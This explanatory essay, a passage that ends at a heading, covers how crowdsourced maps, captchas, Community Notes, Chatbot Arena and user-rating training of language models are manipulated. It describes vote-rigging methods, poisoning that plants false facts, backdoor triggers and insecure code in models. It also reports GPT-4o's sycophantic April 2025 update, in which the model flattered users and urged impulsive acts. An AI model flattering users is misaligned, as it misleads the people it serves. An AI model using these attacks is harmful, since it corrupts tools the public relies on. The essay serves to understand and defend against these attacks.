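Street names don't expire, so a false one can stay on a map until somebody notices it. Google's Map Maker let the public draw roads, rivers and businesses that could then appear on Google Maps. According to the BBC's *Google suspends Map Maker because of vandalism*, the company relied on its own reviewers and trusted users to check the contributions.

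In April 2015 people found a drawing on Google Maps that showed Google's Android mascot urinating on an Apple logo. An established contributor had made it, whom Google's notice called "a strong user in our community" (reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Takes Down Map Maker After Embarrassing Google Maps Hacks*, 2015). Google responded by turning off automatic approval and user review worldwide, so its staff had to check every edit and fell further behind each day. On 12 May it disabled editing in Map Maker altogether, explaining that it was unfair to let people keep adding to a queue it could not clear. Map Maker later returned, but Google closed it for good in 2017.

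Google had good reason to doubt its system of trusted users, but it had no replacement that could handle the volume of edits. An operator that plans to rely on staff review in an emergency needs to know beforehand how many edits its staff can check in a day. It could also limit that review to the most important features, such as landmarks and city names, and let people keep correcting minor ones such as footpaths.

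### A correction that took two hours and a copy that lasted 20 days

OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, publishes every edit immediately and relies on other volunteers to undo the bad ones. On 10 August 2018, a user renamed New York City "Jewtropolis" and made other hateful changes. According to OpenStreetMap's *OSM condemns recent anti-semitic vandalism* (2018), volunteers reversed the edit within two hours and blocked the user.

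Mapbox, which supplies maps to apps such as Snapchat, had already imported the edit. It combined OpenStreetMap with more than 130 other datasets and reviewed changes before publishing them. Its software flagged the new name on 16 August, but a human reviewer approved it by mistake, according to The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018). The slur appeared in Mapbox customers' apps on 30 August, 20 days after the original edit.

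Mapbox's chief executive, Gundersen, gave details in *Zero tolerance for hate speech*. The name was live for four hours, and Mapbox removed it 57 minutes after a customer complained. Phones that had saved a copy of the map could show the name for longer. The person who added the name had attempted more than 80 edits, and Mapbox had blocked all the others.

The workload helps explain the reviewer's mistake. Mapbox reviewed about 70,000 changes on an average day and blocked around 50 cases of vandalism from OpenStreetMap, or one in every 1,400 changes. At ten seconds per change, the work would take 24 people a full eight-hour day, and they would spend nearly all of it approving harmless edits. The software had marked the vandalized change as significant because it affected a major city, but it had not treated "Jew" as an extra warning because the word appears in many legitimate names. Mapbox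 promised to have more than one person review such changes.

A second reviewer would help, but a simpler check would have caught this edit without anyone reading it. Before publishing a change, Mapbox could have confirmed that it was still in OpenStreetMap. Twitter's trending list had the same flaw when it counted posts that users had already deleted. Anyone who copies data should also copy corrections, preferably faster than new edits. A vandal might abuse this by undoing good changes, but that would usually restore an older name that reviewers had already approved.

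### Reviewing before or after publication

The Mapbox case doesn't show that OpenStreetMap's method is better. If 50 bad edits a day each stay up for two hours, that makes 100 hours of vandalism in total. If reviewers stop 49 of them and the other stays up for four hours, the total is four hours. But reviewing edits first also delays good ones. If every change took as long to appear as the New York one, a new bridge would be missing from the map for 20 days.

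An operator can decide separately for each kind of edit whether to check it before publishing. City names rarely change and millions of people see them, so a mistake does much more harm than a delay. A shop's public holiday hours are useless if they appear a week late, and few people will see an error.

Google now checks many edits before publication. Samantaray (2026), in *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*, reports that the company blocked 79 million inaccurate or unverified edits to business profiles in 2025, compared with more than 70 million edits in 2024 that Google described as violating its policies. Users suggested 80 million updates in 2025. Samantaray does not say whether that figure includes the blocked edits. If it doesn't, Google rejected about half of the edits it received. Google also uses its Gemini models to look for abusive place names and emails business owners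 about important edits before they go live. An owner knows the shop's real hours, so the owner's reply is better evidence than the opinion of another user or a model, provided the account belongs to the real owner.

OpenStreetMap has no equivalent count of blocked edits because it publishes edits before they are checked. Its Data Working Group, the volunteers who handle serious disputes and vandalism, dealt with 216 cases in the first quarter of 2018 and 194 in the second, according to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *OSMF updates/2018-07* (2018). These figures include copyright complaints and leave out the many edits that ordinary members undo without involving the group. Research on Pokémon GO players who changed the map for their own advantage found that other users usually repaired the damage within minutes or hours.

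A larger wave began in South Korea after a news report in October 2025 presented OpenStreetMap as a threat to national security. People started deleting military sites and other sensitive places from the map. In *KennyDap's Diary* (KennyDap, 2025), a volunteer describes undoing hundreds of changes in about a week and getting more than 50 accounts banned. The Data Working Group said it would treat the deletions as vandalism, because anything that exists may go on the map. Under that rule, volunteers can settle a dispute by checking an aerial photograph, regardless of why someone deleted the site.

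Some additions are harder to check from above. In August 2026 the group blocked an account that had added fictional surveillance cameras. Ramm writes in *DeFlockerBlocker2026 blocked by woodpeck* that the cameras were arranged to spell offensive words. That pattern showed they were fake, but a few false cameras at ordinary street corners would probably have stayed on the map until somebody checked in person.

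## Collecting labels and comparisons from the public

A map service can check a reported road closure against data from drivers' phones or an aerial photograph. An operator that asks the public to read a blurred word, translate a phrase or choose the better of two answers usually has no such check, because it is asking for answers it doesn't have. It can still mix in questions whose answers it knows, put the same question to several people, and decide who gets which question.

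### One known word and one unknown word

reCAPTCHA was a test that websites used to keep out automated programs, and it also put its users to work transcribing old books and newspapers. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues (2008), in *reCAPTCHA*, describe how two text-recognition programs first read each scanned page. If the programs disagreed about a word, or the word was not in an English dictionary, reCAPTCHA showed it to a user beside a second word that it already knew. Both words were distorted and their order was random. Users who typed the known word correctly passed the test, and the system recorded their reading of the unknown one. The known word was a known-answer check, a question that an operator mixes in to test whether a contributor is reliable.

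Each user's answer counted as one vote and each program's as half a vote, and a reading needed 2.5 votes to win, so one person's answer was never enough. Two users who agreed with each other and with one program could decide a word's reading, but if both programs had misread it, three users had to agree. When the first three users agreed with each other and with neither program, the word also became a known word for testing later users. About 68% of words needed only two people. In a sample of 24,080 words from the New York Times archive, the method got 99.1% right, compared with 83.5% for ordinary recognition software.

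Because the known words came from users, von Ahn and colleagues considered whether someone could corrupt them by submitting false answers. They judged this infeasible, since a program that guessed three known words at random would succeed about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. The calculation is sound for programs, but a person can read the known word, type it correctly, and give a false answer for the other. Users of 4chan planned to do this seven months later.

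### The flood of false answers in 2009

Time magazine ran an online poll to choose the world's most influential person. 4chan users wanted the winner to be their site's founder, who called himself moot, and they wanted the first letters of the top 21 names to spell "marblecake, also the game". Coding Horror's *How Not to Conduct an Online Poll* explains that the poll had no authentication at first, so a program could vote by requesting the same web address repeatedly. The group sent tens of millions of votes this way. The programs stopped working immediately when Time added reCAPTCHA.

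Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009) describes a plan to get automated voting programs working again after reCAPTCHA blocked them from Time's online poll. Participants would type the known word in each test correctly and always type "penis" for the unknown one. If enough unknown words acquired that label and became known words, a program could pass the test by typing "penis" every time.

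Suppose the group supplied a share p of all answers. Members could not choose which words they saw, and neither recognition program would have read a word as "penis". A word could therefore become a known word with that label only if its first three answers all came from the group. The probability of this is p³. reCAPTCHA was handling over 400 million tests a week, and the group typed about 200,000 in total. The assumptions behind the table are that all the group's answers fell in one week and contained the false word, which favors the group.

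| False answers in a week | Share of all answers | Chance that a given word becomes a false known word |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.05% | 1 in 8 billion |
| 20 million | 5% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 86 million | 21.5% | 1 in 100 |
| 186 million | 46% | 1 in 10 |

Von Ahn told Music Machinery that the group would have needed at least 100 times more answers to make any progress, which matches the second row. A false reading could also win a vote after some users had disagreed, which makes a wrong transcription up to ten times as likely as a false known word. Even so, the group probably didn't get any false words into a book.

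The known-answer check contributed little to this result, because the group's guide told voters how to spot the word that reCAPTCHA knew and to type only that one properly. This doubled their speed. Passing the check showed only that a contributor could read, so dishonest contributors could pass it. reCAPTCHA withstood the flood because it assigned words at random and required independent people to agree. Programs that can read distorted text would now pass the check too, so a similar system would depend even more on keeping any one party's share of the answers small.

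Attackers still manipulated Time's poll, because reCAPTCHA slowed down each vote but did not limit how many votes one person could cast. A core group of about a dozen people together typed up to 200 votes a minute, some for more than 40 hours, and their message was intact when Time published the results. Scott C (2009), in *Time.com Hack of reCAPTCHA*, asked reCAPTCHA's chief engineer, Ben Maurer, how to protect a similar poll. Maurer recommended adding a second layer of filtering. The operator should remove suspect votes soon, so that attackers don't enjoy seeing their candidate on top, but not immediately, because an instant response shows them which votes the filter caught.

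### Public suggestions for translations

Microsoft's translation service let contributors choose which translations to work on. Microsoft's *Collaborative Translation Framework (CTF)* explains that readers of a translated page could suggest a better wording or vote for someone else's. Microsoft presented it as an advantage that contributors did not have to be experts in the original language. This made contributing easier, but it also meant that many voters could judge only whether a translation read well.

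In August 2016 Bing Translator began translating "Daesh", the Arabic acronym for the Islamic State group, as "Saudi Arabia". Many Saudis called for a boycott. The Independent's *Microsoft search engine Bing translates Isis acronym 'Daesh' to 'Saudi Arabia'* quotes Microsoft as saying that it fixed the error within hours of learning about it. Mamdouh Najjar, a Microsoft vice president in Saudi Arabia, apologised and, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft slammed for Bing's translation of Isis acronym 'Daesh' to 'Saudi Arabia'*, said the crowdsourcing function could produce such an error when many people, usually more than 1,000, made the same suggestion. Digital Journal adds that a suggestion with that much support became the default translation, but that the cause of this error remained uncertain.

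Najjar's explanation is plausible but unproven. Microsoft published no record of the suggestions, and translation software can also learn a false association from ordinary text. The rule he described was weak in any case, because it set a fixed threshold and let everyone in a group submit the same suggestion for the same word. In reCAPTCHA, by contrast, 1,000 people giving one false answer each would have contributed 0.00025% of a week's answers, scattered over random words.

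Microsoft said it had taken measures to prevent a repeat, and later dropped the public feature. Microsoft (2017) announced that the collaborative framework would stop taking new translations after 31 January 2018. Its replacement, the Translator Hub, let customers customise translations with their own data and decide whether Microsoft could also use the data to improve its general service. A customer who uploaded nonsense would mostly spoil their own translations. *Microsoft MT*, a note by developers whose software used the service, attributes the change to compliance with an EU privacy regulation, so manipulation doesn't seem to have been the official reason.

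### Agreement between people who usually disagree

People who vote on contested political claims often disagree for honest reasons, so an operator can't rely on waiting for three matching answers. Community Notes, a feature of X, lets volunteers write short notes that correct or explain misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach researchers call bridging. Meta and TikTok have adopted similar systems.

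Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the equation at the centre of the system. It predicts how user u will rate note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the average tendency of all users to rate notes as helpful.
- i_u is how much more or less generous this user is than average.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness score.
- f_u is the user's viewpoint, a positive or negative number.
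- f_n is the note's slant on the same scale.

"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The software has no data on anyone's politics. It fits all the numbers together to bring its predictions as close as possible to the ratings, with a penalty for large values. Two users who keep disagreeing about the same notes end up with viewpoints of opposite sign. If a note's support comes from one side only, the product f_u × f_n can account for it, and the helpfulness score, i_n, stays low. X typically publishes a note when i_n is above 0.40.

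In a small example, 100 raters have viewpoints of either −0.5 or +0.5, and μ and every i_u are 0.17, the typical values on X. Subtracting both from the ratings leaves 0.66 for each "helpful" and −0.34 for each "not helpful". With the raters' numbers fixed, the software only has to fit the best straight line to these values, plotted against viewpoint. The line's slope is f_n, and its height at viewpoint zero is i_n.

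| Ratings | Share "helpful" | Score from a plain line | Score with X's penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on each side, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 50 at +0.5 "helpful", 50 at −0.5 "not helpful" | 50% | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 98 at +0.5 "helpful", 2 at −0.5 "not helpful" | 98% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| The same 98 and 2, plus 6 fake accounts at −0.4 that rate the note "helpful" | 98% | 0.51 | 0.41 |

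Only the first and last notes pass the threshold. In the third row, 98 supporters can't outweigh two opponents because all 98 share a viewpoint. A thousand more supporters with that viewpoint would not help much. The rule stops the kind of one-sided voting that worked on Digg, but six more votes are enough to publish a note if they seem to come from people with the opposing viewpoint.

### Creating fake opponents

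The software infers an account's viewpoint from its past ratings, so an attacker can give an account any viewpoint by choosing what it rates. Selvam and colleagues, who included members of X's Community Notes team, tested this with simulated accounts on X's public data. They trained a small model to predict a note's score and slant from its text. Then 100 accounts each rated 100 existing notes as a person with the desired viewpoint would. The accounts' inferred viewpoints were spread between −0.4 and +0.4.

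For each recent note with at least ten ratings, the researchers next calculated how many extra ratings from such accounts would lift its score above 0.40. Of the notes with scores below the median, 7.0% needed fewer than ten extra ratings, or 10.7% if the accounts could take any viewpoint from −1 to +1. The attack works best on mediocre notes, since none of the notes that the system had scored as clearly unhelpful (below −0.05) could be lifted with so few.

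The calculation also showed that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. Suppose all the raters so far have viewpoints near −0.5 and like the note. If somebody at −1 then rates it "not helpful", the best-fitting line slopes upwards from left to right, and its height at zero increases. The software has no ratings from the other side, so it extends the slope and predicts that people there would like the note even more.

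Selvam and colleagues estimated that ten ratings would cost $30.50, which covers ten prepaid phone numbers at $3 each for a month and 50 cents for the time spent voting. A first attempt would probably cost more, because X requires accounts to be six months old before they can rate notes. Keeping ten numbers active for six months would cost $180, which is still cheap for a political campaign, and the accounts could be reused.

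These figures apply only to the central equation, and X has other safeguards. It looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes together, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. The first two mainly catch accounts an attacker reuses. The third hardly affects this attack, which supplies ratings from both sides. A published note also attracts more honest ratings, which may cause it to be taken down again.

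X added another safeguard as a result of the study. It already invites some contributors to rate particular notes, and it now calculates a second score from these invited ratings alone. If that score differs too much from the ordinary one, X does not publish the note. Attackers can no longer count on choosing their target, just as 4chan users couldn't choose their words in reCAPTCHA. If X invited 1% of users to rate each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would cost roughly $3,000 at the study's prices. Unlike stricter identity checks, the safeguard doesn't exclude anyone.

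Attackers may want to keep an accurate note from appearing. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes. When about 20% of raters marked down every helpful note with a particular slant, the system published none of those notes and treated the others as before. If the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could be enough.

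Part of the weakness was a filter that discards raters whose judgements match the final decision less than two thirds of the time. It worked well against a few bad raters. But when about 12% of raters marked down helpful notes of every kind, they changed the final decisions, so their judgements no longer counted as wrong. Filters that remove contributors before a model is trained can fail in the same way. An operator can avoid this by checking some raters' judgements against a source that raters do not control, such as professional fact-checkers.

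Five per cent of X's raters would be about 58,000 people, far more than the ten accounts in the other study. However, Truong and colleagues modelled the suppression of a whole category of notes, with bad raters who were given notes at random. A group that picks its targets could suppress a single note with far fewer people. The simulation also depends on assumptions about how real people rate, so its percentages are less reliable than the general finding that a minority can suppress one side's notes.

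X could require more ratings before it publishes a note, but notes are already slow. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours, by which time most people who will see a post have seen it. X publishes only about 8% of proposed notes.

### How Chatbot Arena ranks AI models

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models chosen by the site. The site names the models only after the visitor votes for the better answer. AI companies advertise their leaderboard positions, so they have a reason to want more votes.

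The site can't rank models simply by how often they win, because one model may have faced harder opponents than another. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the probability that a voter prefers A is:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

The software finds the value for each model's strength that best fits all the votes. It then converts these values to a scale like the one used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A model that is 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time.

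Visitors can often identify a favourite model and vote for it even when the names are hidden, because they write the prompt and models have recognisable styles. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) that asking "Who are you?" identified the model family over 90% of the time. The Arena already discarded votes when an answer contained a model's name, so they also tried sending the same prompts repeatedly to 22 models and training a simple classifier on how often each word appeared in the answers. For most of the models, well-chosen prompts allowed the classifier to tell with over 95% accuracy whether an answer came from that model. Prompts about mathematics or programming and prompts in languages other than English worked best.

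The researchers then simulated an attacker who voted for the target model whenever it seemed to appear and otherwise did not vote. The simulation started from about 1.7 million real Arena votes. Moving the second-ranked model to first place took 696 votes, and moving the fifth-ranked to first took 3,127. The lowest-ranked model they tried needed only 381 votes to rise four places, because it had fewer honest votes to outweigh.

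The attacker has to send far more prompts than votes because the site rarely picks the target model. The 696 votes required an estimated 45,000 prompts, assuming the site picks all models about equally often. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says the site shows the best models more often, so an attacker promoting one of them would probably need fewer prompts.

### What an attack would cost

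Huang and colleagues expressed the price of an attack as:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of the classifier

N is the number of prompts or votes, m is the number the site allows per account, and the brackets round N/m up to a whole number of accounts. On a site with no defences, one account is enough and each action costs almost nothing, so the attacker pays only for the classifier, about $440.

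If the site allows 100 prompts per account and each account costs the attacker $1, the 45,000 prompts need 450 accounts, and the total cost rises only to $890. Rejecting repeated prompts would raise the cost much more, because the attacker would have to train a new classifier for every prompt, at about $2.20 each, which comes to $99,000. Both rules are less effective against a company promoting its own model, because it can recognize the model's answers by hiding a watermark in them or by checking them against a log of everything the model writes.

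When the researchers published their results, the Arena already had bot detection and limits on how fast people could vote, and it was adding reCAPTCHA and user logins. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) also lists limits on votes per IP address and a rule that reduces the influence of repeated prompts. But it points out that the Arena tells companies when testing of their models begins and which aliases the models will have, which could help a dishonest company find its own model.

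Huang and colleagues also proposed a statistical test for suspicious voters. The site calculates how likely an ordinary visitor would be to cast the same votes as a given account, and investigates accounts with very unlikely records. An attacker can avoid detection by following the public ranking in every vote that doesn't involve the target. To catch such attackers, the site could publish slightly altered scores. Someone who followed the altered ranking would make choices that honest voters, who judge the answers themselves, would not. This acts as a known-answer check that the voter can't recognise, but it makes the published leaderboard less accurate.

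### Votes for other models

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears wastes about 99% of their prompts. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang et al., 2025) showed that votes on other models can also change the target's ranking, because the Bradley-Terry model links all the scores.

Votes between two models can change the ranking of two others. Suppose voters have never compared models T and R directly. T won 60 of 100 votes against model C, so it is rated 1.5 times as strong as C. R won 65 of 100 votes against model D, so it is rated about 1.857 times as strong as D. C and D won 50 votes each against each other, so they are rated equal, and R ranks above T. If somebody then adds 12 votes for C over D, the record becomes 62 to 50, and C is rated 1.24 times as strong as D. T is now rated 1.5 × 1.24 = 1.860 times as strong as D, which puts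 it just above R.

Min and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise every model instead of one, then chose each vote to help the target. On the same 1.7 million votes, a target could gain places with hundreds of new votes. In one demonstration, the method moved Microsoft's Phi-3-small up 15 places within about 27,000 votes, while the same number of ordinary votes moved it up one. Huang and colleagues' counts look similar but exclude prompts on which the attacker did not vote. When votes are counted as Min and colleagues count them, the earlier method needed more than 10,000 to gain one place.

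This method also weakens defences that depend on volume, because a few hundred votes could come from a small group of real people who stay within every limit. *InterPol* (2026) simulates an intermediate version that needs less preparation. The attacker recognises only the target and the top three models, and votes against any of those three when the target is absent.

### Later evidence from the Arena

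In January 2025 the Arena said it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. An anonymous internet user has since claimed to have manipulated the rankings with a script to win bets on which company would rank first. The Arena's operators replied that their filters would have discarded such votes, but outsiders cannot verify either account. Such bets let people outside the AI companies profit from changing the ranking too.

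In the best-documented case so far, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 model in LMArena in April 2025. The model was tuned to appeal to human voters, and it ranked second. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the version Meta released to the public lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one people had voted for. Meta had labelled its entry as experimental, but many users assumed the ranking applied to the public model. Checks on voters could not have caught this, because real people had voted for answers they liked. LMArena tightened its rules afterwards.

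*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) looked for the votes whose removal would matter most and found that deleting 0.003% of all votes could change the top-ranked model. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* gives the number as two votes out of 57,477. The result shows that the top two models were practically tied, but not that any two people could choose the winner, because the researchers selected the most influential votes.

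The margins between models are larger elsewhere in the ranking. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) calculated how many forged votes a claim that one model beats another can withstand. Using 1.67 million Arena votes cast up to August 2024, it certified that the order of some well-separated pairs would withstand about 2,000 forged votes, but it could not certify the order of the closest pairs at all.

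Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested three kinds of manipulation on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. False votes raised models by up to 20 places when the attacker could cast as many as 10,000, a tenth of the total. But gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, and it was enough to vote for the target if it appeared and otherwise for the worse of the two models.

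Their second method was to enter extra models. If a model regularly loses to the target but beats the target's rivals, adding copies of it gives the target more wins and the rivals more losses. Adding ten copies moved one target from 19th place to fourth, though most gains were between one and seven places. The method works only if the operator accepts the copies, so a limit on near-identical entries from one company would make it harder.

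In the third method, supporters of a model that is unusually good at Amharic, for example, can write every prompt in Amharic and vote honestly for the better answer. Their model will win more often than it would on ordinary prompts, and they don't need to know which model wrote which answer. Used together, the three methods raised a model by as many as 45 places. An operator can limit the effect of the third method by giving each language or subject a fixed weight in the overall score, however many prompts it receives.

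The Arena could also borrow X's remedy and ask randomly chosen visitors to judge answers to prompts that other people wrote. An attacker could then no longer choose a revealing prompt or keep asking in a favourable language. These visitors would be worse at judging whether an answer met the needs of the prompt's writer, so their votes would be more useful as a check on the main ranking than as a replacement for it. If a few hundred votes could reverse the order of some models, the simplest protection is to show those models as tied, which gives a manipulator less to gain and readers a more accurate ranking.

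## Training a language model on users' ratings

A vote on Chatbot Arena can change a model's ranking but not the model itself. Ratings have more effect when a company trains on them. Most chatbots have buttons for rating an answer, and companies including OpenAI and Meta have used such ratings to change how later versions answer all users.

### From a thumb to a new model

Preference tuning means training a language model to produce the responses that people rated higher. Users rate only a small fraction of responses, so companies often begin by training a reward model, which learns from past ratings to predict how people would rate any response. The language model then writes several responses to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the new version of the language model from differing too much from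 the old one.

This process is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give its result when training works perfectly:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

β sets how strongly training favours high rewards, and Z makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Suppose a man asks whether he should quit his job to sell ice sculptures. The old model encourages him 20% of the time and urges caution 80% of the time. If the reward model scores encouragement one point higher, its probability rises to 40% with β = 1 and to 65% with β = 2. The same ratings can therefore have a mild or a drastic effect, depending on a number the company chooses.

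A company can also train the chatbot directly on ratings, without a reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses single answers marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Both methods make approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to an older copy of the model.

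### What a user controls

A user who rates an answer chooses the question and the rating, but the model writes the answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason people considered user ratings a low risk. Companies also expected the ratings of many honest users to dilute a few bad ones, and researchers had often described preference tuning as shallow, changing a model's tone and manners but not its knowledge.

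Earlier studies of poisoned feedback mostly assumed an attacker who could write the training examples, which an outside contractor might be able to do but an ordinary user cannot. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) summarise several of these studies in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. In 2023, Wan and colleagues used as few as 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative. The same year, Rando and Tramèr corrupted the preference data used to train a reward model, so that a secret phrase made the finished chatbot comply with requests it would normally refuse.

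### An animal that does not exist

Hillel and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with only prompts and ratings. Their simulated attacker asked the model to choose at random between an ordinary answer and a false one, then approved the false answer when it appeared. The formula above helps explain why a random choice is useful. With β = 1, a one-point advantage in reward raises an answer's probability from 50% to 73%, but an answer that starts at 1% rises only to 2.7%. An answer that the model already gives every time can't become more likely.

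Models followed such instructions fairly well. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of trials, and Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, gave it in 47%. At Qwen's rate, one person would need about 214 requests to collect 100 false answers to approve, which would take less than four hours at one request a minute.

The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B-beta, another open model of the same size, with KTO. Of the 2,000 training examples, 10% were malicious and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The researchers generated the malicious examples from templates to imitate a user's history, rather than testing the attack on a live service.

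One set of examples described an invented animal called a wag. Before training, the model chose the false statement about wags over a correct one in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After training, it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker's requests had also included the question that ordinary users would ask. Guessing would give 50%, so even 65% is only a moderate preference for the false statement, but it is a large increase from 5%.

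The lack of control over the answer did limit the damage. When Hillel and colleagues put false answers directly into the training data, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated the falsehood in 93% of open-ended answers.

False financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500, was easier to plant. The untrained model already accepted it in 34% of multiple-choice questions, and 200 malicious examples among 2,000 raised this to 81%. With only 100 malicious examples and 10,000 clean ones, the model still accepted the false news 73% of the time. Its scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed in any of these experiments, so the test would not have revealed the attack.

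### Where the attack fell short

The attack was much weaker on open questions, which are what people usually ask chatbots, than on choices between two statements. When asked what a wag was or how the stock market was doing, the model generally gave its original answer, even after training on sets of up to 5,000 examples in which as many as 40% were malicious. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, false content appeared in 16% of answers, but an attack that needs half of all the training data poses little threat to a large service.

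Insecure code was a serious exception. With the standard 200 malicious examples, 60% of the model's open-ended solutions skipped a basic security check. The check confirms that a program is connected to the right server, and code without it still runs, so a programmer could easily miss the fault. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it contradict what it has learned. If that is right, changes in a chatbot's habits, such as which software library or brand it recommends, are a greater danger than invented facts.

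The training method also made a large difference. Under DPO, the paper reports an 11% rate of false choices in multiple-choice questions, relative to the untuned model, and 5% in open-ended answers. The paper describes these effects as comparable to those under KTO, but both rates are far below the 65% reported for KTO.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In its tests, 10% of the DPO training pairs favoured answers that expressed a negative view of AI. The models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of these pairs, but this preference only partly carried over to their responses to new prompts. DPO teaches a model to rank one answer above another, which doesn't necessarily make the model likely to write the higher-ranked answer.

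DPO is not a reliable defence. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisoned 8% of the data for a small model that answers questions about images, and on one task the model gave the attacker's answer about 80% of the time. On two tasks, the effect was strong by the second pass through the data and remained through the fifth. In both 2026 studies the attacker controlled the training data, so their results are weak evidence of what a user with only a thumbs-up button could do.

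Nobody has published a test of the Hillel attack against the safeguards of a commercial chatbot. A company may train on only a sample of its ratings. If it keeps one rating in a hundred, an attacker who needs 100 ratings in the training set has to send about 10,000. The company may also discard near-identical prompts or ratings from suspicious accounts.

### Why the number of bad examples can matter more than their share

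In the test with financial news, halving the number of malicious examples and adding thousands of clean ones lowered the attack's success rate only from 81% to 73%. Most of the clean examples had nothing to do with the stock market, so they did little to correct what the model had learned from the false headline. A group that plants a rare signal in a set of résumés has the same advantage, because few other résumés contain the signal.

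Souly and colleagues showed this most clearly in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large collection of text. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 planted documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest model's.

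The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on examples of good answers. The planted examples taught a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success, so a larger service gains little protection from its extra honest data.

These experiments apply only partly to user ratings, because the attackers wrote the poisoned text themselves and used trigger phrases that were absent from the clean data. False ratings on a subject that many people ask about would compete with honest ratings on the same subject, so the share of false ratings would matter again. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their attacks, and they did not test whether planted behaviour survives the full training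 of a commercial chatbot. The experiments therefore do not establish 250 as a universal threshold or show that 100 false ratings would be enough on every topic.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user ratings changing a chatbot involved no attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

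The update combined several changes, including fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and down. OpenAI had tested the changes separately and thought each was an improvement. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the combination had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

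OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares it with the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the formal tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

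The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because it measured much the same thing. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the product. If training on these ratings makes a model more flattering, and users give flattering answers a thumbs-up more often, the test will record an improvement. Only the expert testers judged the model by a different standard.

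Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to the investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but the company overruled them when A/B tests showed users kept coming back. This account is blunter than OpenAI's but consistent with it.

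By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the longer account it promised to:

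- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good;
- add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to expert testers' impressions;
- consider an early trial phase for users who volunteer to give direct feedback;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

### How far ordinary ratings can move a model

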